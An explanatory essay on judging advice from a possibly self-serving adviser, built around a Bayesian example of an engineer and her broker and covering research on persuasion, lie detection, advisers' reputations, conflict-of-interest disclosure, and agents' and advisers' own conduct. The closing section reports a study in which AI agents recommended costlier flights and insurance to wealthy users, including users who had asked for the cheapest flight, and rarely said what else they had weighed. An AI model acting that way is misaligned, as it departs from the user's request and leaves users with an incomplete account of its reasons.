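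Other unorthodox authors eventually freed him, because their theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of the theories had to be false, yet all of them had seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history. He now sides with the professors. If someone offers him a clever argument against them, he says that it makes complete sense, but he does not change his mind.

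In his view, this is what Bayes' rule requires. If a false argument sounds just as good as a true one, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". The likelihood ratio is 1, so he should believe what he believed before.

Suppose the engineer thinks, before she hears the broker's case, that the sale has a 20 per cent chance of being good for her. (All the figures here are invented.) An ordinary broker has a 90 per cent chance of producing a case she cannot fault if the sale is good, and a 30 per cent chance if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing such a case raises her estimate to 43 per cent.

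A skilled advocate can produce a faultless case 95 per cent of the time for a good sale and 90 per cent of the time for a bad one. The ratio is then about 1.06, so although his case may be more polished than the ordinary broker's, her estimate should rise only to 21 per cent. She would need about twenty independent arguments with this ratio to raise her estimate as much as one argument from the ordinary broker would, and the arguments he prepares for the same sale are not independent.

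She does not know which kind of broker she has. Let the honest brokers be the ordinary ones, who drop most bad sales but sometimes misjudge one, and let the self-serving ones be skilled advocates. The weight of the argument then depends on how likely she thinks it is that her broker is self-serving:

| Chance that the broker is self-serving | Likelihood ratio of a faultless case | Chance that the sale is good |
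|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 43% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 100% | 1.06 | 21% |

The 10 per cent row uses the earlier base rate, and the 25 per cent row uses her estimate after the broker set a short deadline. At either level of suspicion, the argument should still change her view a good deal, mainly because she believes her broker would probably have kept quiet about a bad sale. Her failure to find a mistake adds very little.

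Alexander published *Epistemic learned helplessness*, under the pen name Yvain, partly in answer to a friend who complained that people lack the skill of believing arguments. Readers on the forum LessWrong added a practical reason to be hard to persuade. Someone with a reputation for giving in to good arguments attracts people who want to exploit that, so this person's advisers are more likely than other people's to be self-serving.

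Another reader suggested that odd theories so often have good arguments behind them because sensible people drop the ones with poor arguments before the rest of the public hears of them. This can happen even when the adviser is honest. A client who hears a case for an unusual investment should expect it to be impressive, because nobody would have brought her a weak one.

### Objections to ignoring arguments

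A client who never lets an argument persuade her can't learn from her adviser's reasons, and learning from them is a large part of what she wants from him. One LessWrong reader complained that Alexander's rule only restates a person's ignorance, and that his essay doesn't explain how people can get better at telling good arguments from bad. Another replied that most people, in most fields, should not trust their ability to do this. Alexander grants that taking ideas seriously is a skill, but says people should learn it last, after all the skills that help to show which ideas are correct. Training would not help the engineer by Friday, but it would make her harder to fool and so raise the likelihood ratio.

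A third reader proposed a middle course of believing an argument when you understand it, but not merely because you cannot answer it. This is good advice against bluster, but Alexander presumably thought he understood Velikovsky. The same reader claimed to be able to question a much cleverer person well enough to expose false arguments, provided the other person could not make up evidence. But a broker with a pile of reports can mislead you without making anything up, by choosing which reports to show you.

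A person who follows the rule also keeps any mistaken beliefs they already hold. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States. Almost everyone involved, up to the Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments for it. When the Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent, and he gave no reasons. He may have been right because he ignored a clever case, as Alexander recommends. But someone who sided with respected opinion, as Alexander does on ancient history, would have supported sterilisation.

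People who hold the standard view also have trouble noticing when it is wrong. One LessWrong reader admitted he had never looked up the scientific case for plate tectonics and would probably lose an argument with someone who believed the Earth was shrinking. He is right about plate tectonics, but he would defend a mistaken orthodoxy the same way.

Alexander concedes much of this on Slate Star Codex. He is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. But they are also more likely to end up believing Velikovsky, or worse. This is a reasonable defence of the rule for most individuals, though it depends on other people not following it.

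At one point Alexander goes further than his reasoning supports, saying he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right. If the engineer gave the sale a 20 per cent chance of being good before the skilled advocate spoke, she should still give it about 20 per cent afterwards. With most of her savings at stake, that chance may be reason enough to look further.

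The last objection is that the habit spreads. Someone who has learned to distrust her judgement in ancient history may come to distrust it on any subject that seems hard, even in her own profession. She then keeps interrupting her thinking to wonder what cleverer people would say, and never follows an idea far enough to find out whether it works. Alexander says he has avoided this and still trusts his own reason on most matters, except when he meets notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The calculation supports that limit, because the likelihood ratio depends on how well a particular person can check a particular kind of argument, so the engineer may be unable to judge arguments about share prices and still be right to trust herself about whether a bridge will stand.

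### When an argument should still move her

The second figure in the likelihood ratio matters most. It is the chance that the broker could have produced this argument if his conclusion were false. The broker's skill raises that chance, but for some arguments it makes little difference. If he says that the engineer's account has charged her the same fee twice, she can add up the charges on her statements, and his cleverness can't change the result if she checks each line. An argument that she can verify completely deserves its full weight, regardless of who offers it or why.

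Few arguments about a company's future are like that. She can check that the contract expires this year, but not that the broker has told her everything relevant to its renewal. Checking his facts protects her from lies, but not from the way he chose which facts to tell her.

The engineer can limit how much the broker selects the evidence by choosing a test before either of them knows the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. She could similarly ask the broker which three figures in the firm's next quarterly report would change his mind, and write down his answer before the report comes out. If he names results that would count against selling and the firm reports poor ones instead, she has evidence for selling that he could not have picked afterwards. Waiting for the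 report may mean letting Friday pass.

Evidence against the adviser's own interest also deserves more weight. In the prosecutor's example, the judge never acquits a guilty person, because the prosecutor has no reason to let the test clear anyone who is guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when a persuader has chosen the evidence that best serves his purposes and the listener still takes the action he likes least, she can be certain that it is the right one. A real client can't be certain, because she may have misunderstood what the adviser wants. But if the engineer's broker earns a fee only when she trades, she can give more weight to figures he shows her that favour keeping the shares than to figures that favour selling.

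The engineer can also measure how easily arguments fool her. Alexander learned how easily they fooled him by reading several theories that could not all be true. She could ask her broker to make his best case for keeping the shares. If it is plainly weaker than his case for selling, that is some evidence for selling, though a self-serving broker might not try very hard. If it convinces her just as thoroughly, his arguments can move her in either direction, and she should return to her earlier estimate of about a 20 per cent chance that the sale is good.

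## What manner, first impressions and disclosure reveal

The engineer had probably known her broker for years when he called about the shares. He sounded calm and sure of himself before he had made any argument. His earlier advice had seemed sensible, and he would tell her his fee if she asked. People rely on signs like these when they cannot judge the advice itself. But the broker largely controls these signs, so they help her only if a self-serving broker would find them hard to imitate.

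### Manner

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges saw or heard a short message and decided on the spot, without training or a polygraph. They were right 54 per cent of the time overall, as mentioned earlier, but they recognised 61 per cent of the truths and only 47 per cent of the lies, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

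Suppose the engineer is as good at spotting lies as the average judge in these studies, and that self-serving brokers sound like the studies' liars and other brokers like the truth-tellers. Judges took 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths for lies, so if her broker seems dishonest to her, the likelihood ratio is 47/39, or about 1.2. Her estimate of the probability that he is self-serving then rises from 10 per cent to about 12. If he seems honest, it falls to about 9.

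Even this may be too generous, because a broker who misleads her with well-chosen facts has told no lie and may not feel that he has done anything wrong. Bond and DePaulo argue that people judge other people's lies far more harshly than their own. People expect a liar to be ashamed and afraid of exposure, and to fidget and look away, but the liar usually thinks of the lie as a harmless exaggeration or omission and feels little guilt. An honest person can also look guilty. In the pooled studies, people seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed, so a broker desperate to save his client from a loss might sound less honest than one who has made the same pitch a hundred times.

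If she asked a friend known as a good judge of character to listen in, the friend would probably do no better than she would. The same two psychologists reported in 2008 that judges barely differ in skill.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond conclude that people rarely use the wrong cues to detect lies, and that the cues are weak because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. They compared the behaviour that makes people suspicious with the behaviour that accompanies lying, and found that the two overlapped heavily. People claim to rely on eye contact, but it was only weakly related to their judgements (a correlation of −0.15). They were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Teaching people what to look for should therefore help less than finding ways to make liars behave differently from truth-tellers.

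The correlation with incompetence is a problem for anyone with a cleverer adviser. A broker who speaks fluently and has his figures ready will tend to seem honest because he seems able, but his ability is weak evidence of his aims.

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis also believed people too often. In a typical experiment half the messages are lies, but at the average rates people would accept 57 per cent of all messages as true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this tendency to presume that others are honest, whether or not they are, truth bias. His truth-default theory holds that people start from belief. Street disputes that they simply fall back on a default. On his account, they adapt to the context and make informed judgements when behaviour offers few clues. If most of the people you deal with are honest and you can't tell from their faces whether they are lying,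 believing them is a reasonable policy.

Whether it is reasonable depends on how many liars there are, and unlike most of life, the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this even split in mind. If 90 of every 100 messages were true and people judged them as they do in the laboratory, they would be right about 55 of the truths and 5 of the lies, which is 60 per cent overall. If 90 of every 100 were lies, they would be right only 48 per cent of the time. Someone who believed everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time in the first case, but would never catch a liar. The engineer should therefore not take 54 per cent as her chance of being right about her broker. The likelihood ratio is more useful to her because it stays the same however many brokers are dishonest, as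 long as she judges them in the same way.

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, so a longtime client might judge an adviser's honesty more accurately than their figures suggest. She might also do worse, since they found that people tend to regard whoever they are talking to as honest.

### First impressions

Knowing an adviser for years helps only if he has given advice that the client could judge. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) studied how people come to trust an adviser when they can judge only some of his advice.

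Researchers showed 1,274 Australian adults videos of two financial advisers, played by actors. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other gave incorrect advice, and participants chose which to follow. Every correct choice earned an entry in a draw for 50 Australian dollars. Two topics were easy (paying off credit card debt and merging retirement accounts) and two were hard (spreading money across different shares and choosing an index fund by its fees). All the actors used the same scripts. The researchers varied the order of the topics and of the good and bad advice, the advisers' age and sex, and whether a professional credential appeared on the screen.

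Participants chose the good advice 83 per cent of the time, and more than 90 per cent of the time on credit card debt. Afterwards they compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. Some advisers gave good advice on the easy first and last topics and bad advice on the two hard topics in between. Participants rated them about as trustworthy and competent as advisers who had been right all four times. Advisers who were right only on the two hard topics had also given good advice half the time, but participants trusted them less than any others except those who had been wrong every time. The published version, *First Impressions Matter*, adds that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

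The Center for Retirement Research's *Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?*, a summary for the general public, concludes that an adviser can win a client's trust by confirming what she already believes, and then keep it while giving her bad advice on hard topics. That is a fair reading, but the advisers in the experiment confirmed people's views by giving correct advice that most people already agreed with, and none began by praising a client's mistakes.

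Part of the result is also to be expected, because clients who can't tell good advice from bad on index funds won't trust an adviser less for giving bad advice on them. A second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) showed similar videos to 2,003 people and compared two ways a client might learn from advice she doesn't understand. A rational client ignores the advice, since she can't use it to judge the adviser. A client with confirmation bias counts it as good if she already thinks well of him and bad if she doesn't.

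The difference grows quickly. Suppose a client starts with a 50 per cent chance that her adviser is good, and that good advisers give good advice 75 per cent of the time and bad ones 25 per cent. If she sees that his first piece of advice is good, the likelihood ratio of 3 raises her estimate to 75 per cent. He then gives her three pieces she cannot understand. A rational client stays at 75 per cent, while a biased client multiplies her odds by 3 each time and goes to 90, 96 and then 99 per cent, although she has learned nothing since the first piece.

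Agnew and colleagues estimate that 63 per cent of their participants learned in the biased way. In an example based on their model, both kinds of client would pay 176 dollars more for an hour with the preferred adviser after his first good piece of advice. After three more pieces of advice, all unclear, the biased client would pay 214 dollars more, while the rational client would still pay 176 dollars more. These numbers are rough because the researchers had only four choices and a question about fees from which to infer how each person learned. Their model also treated everyone as either fully biased or fully rational, though they accept that many people may fall somewhere between.

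Outside the laboratory, people trust advisers just as easily. Agnew and colleagues recount how the Australian financial regulator recruited consumers to report on meetings with real advisers. More than 80 per cent said they trusted their adviser, but only 5 per cent had received good advice by objective ratings.

Showing the credential "Certified Financial Planner" also made participants about 5 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser at the first meeting, whatever the quality of the advice. That credential is genuine and well regarded in Australia. But when the researchers asked people beforehand to rank 11 credentials, two that the researchers had made up, "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation", were the second and third most popular.

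Suppose the engineer's broker began, years ago, by telling her to pay off her credit card. Nearly any broker would have said this, including one who planned to live off her commissions, so the likelihood ratio for his aims is close to 1. The advice is only slight evidence of his competence, because she already knew the answer. She can guard against confirmation bias by noting, each time he advises her, whether she could have told if he was wrong. When she later counts only the advice she could judge, she may find that it covers just two or three easy questions, despite her long experience of him.

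### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An adviser has a conflict of interest when he gains from giving advice that is worse for the client. The usual remedy is to make him disclose the conflict, which regulators hope will let the client allow for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy using jars of coins.

The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be either advisers or clients ("estimators" in the study). The advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between 10 and 30 dollars. The clients read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then estimated its value. A client could earn up to 5 dollars for an accurate estimate and nothing if it was more than 5 dollars off.

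One group of advisers earned money on the same terms, so they wanted their clients to be right. The others earned more the further the client overestimated, up to 5.50 dollars. Half of these conflicts stayed hidden. In the rest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the client that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages over six jars, whose true values averaged 18.16 dollars:

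| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's private estimate** | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| **Adviser's suggestion** | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| **Client's estimate** | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| **Size of the client's error** | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| **Client's pay per round** | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| **Adviser's pay per round** | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.86 |

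Disclosure made the advice worse. The average suggestion rose by 4 dollars, and clients did not adjust for the increase. The gap between the suggestion and the client's own estimate grew by only about 2.50 dollars, which could be due to chance. Clients' errors grew, and they earned less while their advisers earned more, though the changes in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

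Oddly, the table shows that the average estimate with disclosure, 18.14 dollars, almost matched the true average. But individual estimates were widely scattered, and clients were paid only for getting a particular jar right. Most people also underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought clients closer to the truth by accident, which is why clients whose advisers had a hidden conflict did about as well as those whose advisers had none.

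To remove this problem, Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each client kept the same adviser throughout. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time clients clearly discounted the advice when they knew of the conflict, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than clients who did not know.

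### Why clients correct too little

People's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even when they know they should ignore it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, each with a suggested answer 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

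Clients may also not want to correct for an adviser's conflict of interest. Many people accept that doctors in general respond to such conflicts, but few can imagine their own doctor doing so. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Some clients trust an adviser more after he discloses a conflict, because he seems open or because they assume a company that pays him must think well of him.

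Even a client who distrusts the advice may follow it out of embarrassment. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two die rolls to a client. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average as the other, but some advisers won a roll of their own only if the client picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 per cent of clients took it if the adviser hadn't disclosed this interest, and 81 per cent did if the adviser had. Clients who were told trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser, and refusing would have looked like an accusation.

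The pressure eased when clients learned of the conflict privately from someone other than the adviser, when they could decide away from him, or when they had time to think. The engineer should look up the broker's fees without asking him, if she can, and wait until after the call to give him her answer. His Friday deadline gives the pressure less time to wear off.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

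An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice can inflate it to compensate, which Cain and his co-authors call strategic exaggeration. He may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested each explanation separately. According to a summary by Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down so that clients would not dismiss it. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger, since participants thought it less unethical to mislead a client who knew about the conflict.

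Not all researchers find these reactions. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* describes an experiment in which disclosure made no overall difference. The advisers expected no drastic reaction from clients, and they did not think deception was more acceptable after disclosure.

### Whether reputation solves the problem

The coin-jar advisers were anonymous, and clients could not avoid one who had misled them. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the finding that disclosure can increase bias, but found that the effect shrank or reversed when participants gained experience and advisers could build a reputation. Loewenstein and colleagues add that disclosure may work better when clients can punish advisers for bias.

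Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying far too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers a narrow range in which the true value lay, and many advisers suggested numbers outside it, so clients who then saw the true value could often tell that the adviser had lied. The experiment with punishment made lies even easier to catch, because the system automatically caught the adviser if the client chose to penalise bad advice. Real advisers can usually say that they believed what they told the client, and often they did. Cain and Banker point out that many analysts who rated Enron a "strong buy" may have been sincere. A doctor paid by a drug company seldom chooses to harm a patient, but when it is uncertain which treatment is best, he tends to conclude that it is the one he is paid to favour.

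Cain is defending his own experiments here, but the designs do differ. That difference does not show that disclosure usually backfires. Coin-jar experiments are also unrealistic, because a student who misleads a stranger about a jar of coins has no licence to lose and no professional standards to meet. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) makes a similar point about the coin-jar experiment, that dishonesty is likely to be common where it carries little or no penalty.

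Reputation probably protects a client when she can find out afterwards that her adviser misled her, but the engineer mostly can't. If she sells and the shares double, her broker can say, perhaps correctly, that nobody could have known.

### What to ask about pay

She should still ask, because without an answer she does not know which way his advice is likely to lean. She should ask what he earns if she sells and what he earns if she keeps the shares, since "Do you have a conflict of interest?" invites a vague reply. A broker may make little on the sale and much more on what she buys with the proceeds, so she should also ask whether he earns more on some of those products than on others, and whether anyone besides her pays him or his firm. She should get the answers in writing.

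A client who learns that her broker has a conflict of interest may change her estimate that he is self-serving less than she expects. Suppose, with invented figures, that her estimate starts at 10 per cent, and that 90 per cent of self-serving brokers earn more if the client sells, but so do 60 per cent of the others, because that is how the trade pays people. The conflict is then 1.5 times as likely if he is self-serving as if he is not, and her estimate rises to only 14 per cent. If she can confirm that he earns the same whatever she does, which is true of 10 per cent of self-serving brokers and 40 per cent of the others, the ratio is 0.25 and her estimate falls below 3 per cent.

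A client also shouldn't drop an adviser just because he discloses a conflict of interest. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which disclosing a conflict made people keener to change advisers, even when they could see that the advice was good. A client who reacts this way may lose an honest adviser and still give too much weight to the next one's advice.

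Pay influences what advisers recommend, but knowing the fee does not tell a client how much to correct for it. The coin-jar advisers with a disclosed conflict all had the same incentive, and their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by 7.10 dollars on average. The standard deviation, a measure of how much they differed from one another, was 6.35 dollars. Subtracting 7 dollars from everyone's advice would have corrected too much for the honest advisers and far too little for the worst. The right correction also changed with disclosure. Advisers with a hidden conflict added only 3.32 dollars, so a client used to subtracting that amount would have ended up almost 4 dollars too high after her adviser disclosed his conflict.

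The engineer can't even subtract, because her broker has told her to sell without giving her a number. His fee gives him a reason to say so, but he would earn the same fee if he honestly believed the shares were about to fall.

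## Comparing the advice with the adviser's own conduct

The engineer would learn more about her broker's aims by finding out what he advises when he earns nothing from a sale. If his advice stays the same, the fee is probably not the reason for it.

To study advisers' aims, researchers look for two situations in which an honest adviser would say the same thing but the adviser's own gain differs, and check whether the advice changes. One of the situations often comes from the adviser's own affairs, since people who advise others on houses or investments usually have some themselves. The method works only if both situations call for the same advice, and most disputes about this research are about whether they do.

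### Estate agents' own houses

An American estate agent who gets a client a better price keeps very little of the increase. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, explain that the commission is usually 6 per cent, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent split equally. Each gives about half of his share to his firm, so the seller's agent ends up with 1.5 per cent. If the house sells for an extra 10,000 dollars, he earns 150 dollars more and his client about 9,400. He also pays for much of the advertising and spends his time showing people round. If another week of this costs him 200 dollars, he gains by waiting only if the price rises by more than 13,333 dollars. He therefore has a reason to tell his client to accept the first decent offer. When he sells his own house, he keeps nearly all of any increase, so he has no such reason to hurry.

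Levitt and Syverson compared agents' sales of their own houses with their sales for clients, using records of 98,038 houses listed between 1992 and 2002 and sold in 34 Chicago suburbs. Agents owned 3,330 of them. Even on the same block, agents' houses sold for about 48,000 dollars more on average, but they also tended to be larger and newer, so the researchers estimated how much each recorded feature added to the price. Allowing for the city, the year and the size of the house reduced the gap to 4.8 per cent. Adding details such as age and style reduced it to 4.2 per cent, and adding words from the advertisements, such as "granite" or "handyman", reduced it to 3.8. When they also compared houses only with others on the same block, the gap was 3.7 per cent, or about 7,700 dollars on a house at the median price. Agents' houses also stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

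If agents were exploiting what they knew, the gap should be larger where clients knew less. An owner whose house resembles her neighbours' can judge its value from what theirs sold for, but on a block of varied houses she depends more on her agent. Owners also depended on agents more before sale prices appeared online. A buyer without an agent, in turn, has nobody to contradict what the seller's agent says. The gap followed this pattern:

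| | Extra price for agents' own houses | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Block with varied houses** | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| **Block in between** | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| **Block with similar houses** | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| **Listed 1992–1995** | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| **Listed 1996–1999** | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| **Listed 2000–2002** | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| **Buyer had no agent** | 5.2% | – |
| **Buyer had an agent** | 3.3% | – |

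The extra days on the market for blocks of similar houses and in the two later periods could be due to chance, but the price differences are clearer. Clients' houses sold for about the same whether or not the buyer had an agent, so agents seem to have bargained hard with unrepresented buyers only when selling their own houses. They had a reason not to bargain hard when selling a client's house, because an agent who finds an unrepresented buyer earns double the commission and doesn't want to lose the sale.

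### Whether the agents' houses were simply better

Agents may own nicer houses in ways that the records miss, but Levitt and Syverson reply that nicer houses should sell faster, and the agents' houses sold more slowly. They give the same answer to the suggestion that agents work harder on their own sales. Agents' greater patience could explain the gap by itself only if ordinary sellers were willing to give up 3.7 per cent of the price to sell 9.5 days sooner, which is like borrowing at 140 per cent a year.

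Levitt and Syverson's reply about nicer houses is weaker than it looks, because some attractive features in their own results went with a slower sale. Houses advertised with the word "granite" sold for over 9 per cent more than otherwise similar ones and took 12 days longer to sell. Those advertised with "gourmet" sold for 6 per cent more and took 9 days longer. Other words, such as "state-of-the-art", went with a higher price and a quicker sale. Unrecorded luxuries could still have caused both the higher prices and the longer waits. Levitt and Syverson estimated that if the unrecorded differences worked like the recorded ones, the true gap would be 3.4 per cent in price and 5.7 days in time to sell.

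Later research suggests that this correction was much too small. In *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020) developed a way to pick out the informative parts of a property's written description. When they accounted for this information, the premium that earlier studies had reported for agents' own houses disappeared. In an earlier version, Liu, Nowak and Smith's *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), agents in Phoenix and Atlanta seemed to sell their own houses for 3 to 4 per cent more until the researchers accounted for the descriptions.

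This is a serious challenge, since a gap of the same size vanished in two other cities. Unrecorded differences between houses might also explain why the Chicago gap was larger on varied blocks, where such differences are probably greater. They don't so easily explain why the gap shrank as prices went online. Levitt and Syverson also had records of sales but not of what agents told their clients, so some agents may have bargained harder for themselves without advising anyone badly. The commission clearly gives agents a reason to hurry their clients, but 3.7 per cent probably overstates what this costs the clients, and the true figure could be close to zero.

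### Houses that the agent's firm is selling

Instead of comparing agents' own houses with other people's, researchers can compare agents who have more to gain from a recommendation with agents who have less. *In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Han and Hong, 2014) does this for buyers' agents. In about a fifth of North American house sales, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent work for the same firm. Firms often pay agents a bonus for these in-house sales, which gives the buyer's agent a reason to show clients the firm's listings first. But an in-house sale can also suit the buyer, for example because the agent knows those houses well.

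Han and Hong could not see the bonuses, so they looked for agents who were likely to get them. Some firms take a share of the commission on every sale, so they gain from handling both sides and are more likely to reward agents for it. Others charge their agents a flat fee and let them keep the commission. A bonus should also be more tempting when the seller's side offers the buyer's agent less than the usual 2.5 per cent.

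The researchers had records of over 200,000 sales in one large metropolitan area from 2001 to 2009. Agents whose firms took a share were about 1 percentage point more likely to make an in-house sale, and about 4 points more likely when the commission on offer was also low. In March 2006 a new law began to require agents to explain their position to clients in writing before an in-house sale. The link between agents' pay and in-house sales then largely disappeared. If it had existed only because these agents found better matches within their firms, a warning to clients should not have weakened it. (Disclosure seems to have worked better here than in the coin-jar experiments.)

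To estimate how often this steering harmed buyers, Han and Hong inferred each buyer's tastes from the house they bought, then estimated whether a similar house from another firm would have suited them better. In 64.3 per cent of in-house sales, the firm's own house was the better match. The other 35.7 per cent is an upper limit on the share of in-house buyers who ended up with the wrong house because of their agents, since some may have accepted a slightly worse house for a quicker or easier purchase. The estimate also depends on a model that makes some mistakes. It implies that nearly 5 per cent of people who bought from another firm would have been better off with a house from their own agent's firm, although no agent had a bonus to gain by steering them away from it.

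### Financial advisers who follow their own bad advice

Canadian financial advisers often earn commission from the funds they recommend. Some funds pay the adviser about 5 per cent of the purchase up front, and most pay between 0.25 and 1 per cent a year for as long as the client stays invested. Many of these funds are expensive and perform poorly, so a client could reasonably suspect that advisers recommend them for the commission.

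*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) compares what advisers bought for themselves with what their clients bought. Three Canadian firms supplied records from 1999 to 2013 for more than 500,000 clients and for 4,733 advisers who kept their own investments at the firm. Clients had only 1.4 per cent of their money in index funds, which track the market cheaply, and advisers had 1.1 per cent. Both groups tended to buy funds that had recently done well. Clients' funds charged an average of 2.36 per cent a year, and advisers' funds charged 2.41 per cent.

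After fees, clients earned 2.67 per cent a year less than a benchmark with similar risks. Advisers earned 2.46 per cent less than the benchmark on their own investments, even counting the commissions on their purchases. Advisers and their clients often bought the same funds at the same time. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 39 per cent chance that at least one of his clients also bought it for the first time that month, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the clients of another adviser picked at random.

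To test whether clients had chosen advisers who shared their tastes, the researchers followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. If the new adviser's other clients bought more recent winners than the old adviser's clients had, the newcomers also began to buy more of them. On average, they moved about 30 per cent of the way from the old group's habits to the new group's. The advisers were therefore influencing what their clients bought.

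Advisers don't seem to hold bad funds just so that they can tell clients they own them. Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them, and advisers who left the industry went on buying actively managed funds that were about as expensive for their type as before. Someone who wanted only to set an example could also have copied his clients' portfolios exactly. This would have raised the average adviser's return by 1.1 percentage points a year, because the funds he picked for himself did even worse than the ones his clients held.

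The comparison isn't perfect, because an adviser earns a commission on his own purchases, which makes an expensive fund cost him less than it costs a client. Even with that discount, these funds were not good investments, and the simplest explanation is that most of the advisers believed in them. Their advice was probably sincere, but a client with 100,000 dollars would have lost about 2,670 dollars a year by following it.

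Comparing advice with conduct can therefore show that an adviser treats his client differently from himself, but not that he is making the same mistake for both. If the engineer's broker sold his own shares in the firm last week, he probably believes his advice to sell, but he may still be wrong about the contract.

The comparison also doesn't show where a sincere belief came from. Commissions may have shaped it, as a drug company's payments can sway an honest doctor. Linnainmaa and colleagues also suggest that people who doubt the value of actively managed funds are less likely to become advisers. The results are averages, so they could hide a minority of advisers who knowingly put their own income first. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study by Tomas Dvorak that compared the pension plans advisory firms run for their own staff with the plans they design for clients. The two were usually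 similar, but where they differed, the clients' funds were more expensive.

### Varying the client instead

AI agents, programs that can search and act on a user's behalf, have no savings or houses of their own to compare with their advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether an agent gave different advice to different people who asked for the same thing.

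The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy, and each had a struggling counterpart who matched in the other four respects. In some trials the agents could look up these details in a profile, and in others they could read ten emails that hinted at them. Each agent then searched a fixed list of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes and recommended five. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on 13 AI models and compared the average price of what the agents recommended to wealthy users and to struggling ones.

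Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where their results were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. On average, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user, and the flights recommended to struggling users cost $51 less.

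Some of this may be good advice. A rich traveller may well prefer business class, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their price gaps alone don't show that anyone was worse off. But some users had asked for the cheapest flight, and for them wealth should have made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless recommended flights that cost an average of 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to struggling ones. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. With two other models the gap almost closed when the user asked for the cheapest flight:

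| Gap in flight price, in dollars | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full profile, all requests** | 177 | 107 | 198 |
| **Finances hidden, all requests** | 17 | −11 | 4 |
| **Emails only, all requests** | 91 | 23 | 59 |
| **Request for the cheapest flight** | 208 | 21 | 20 |

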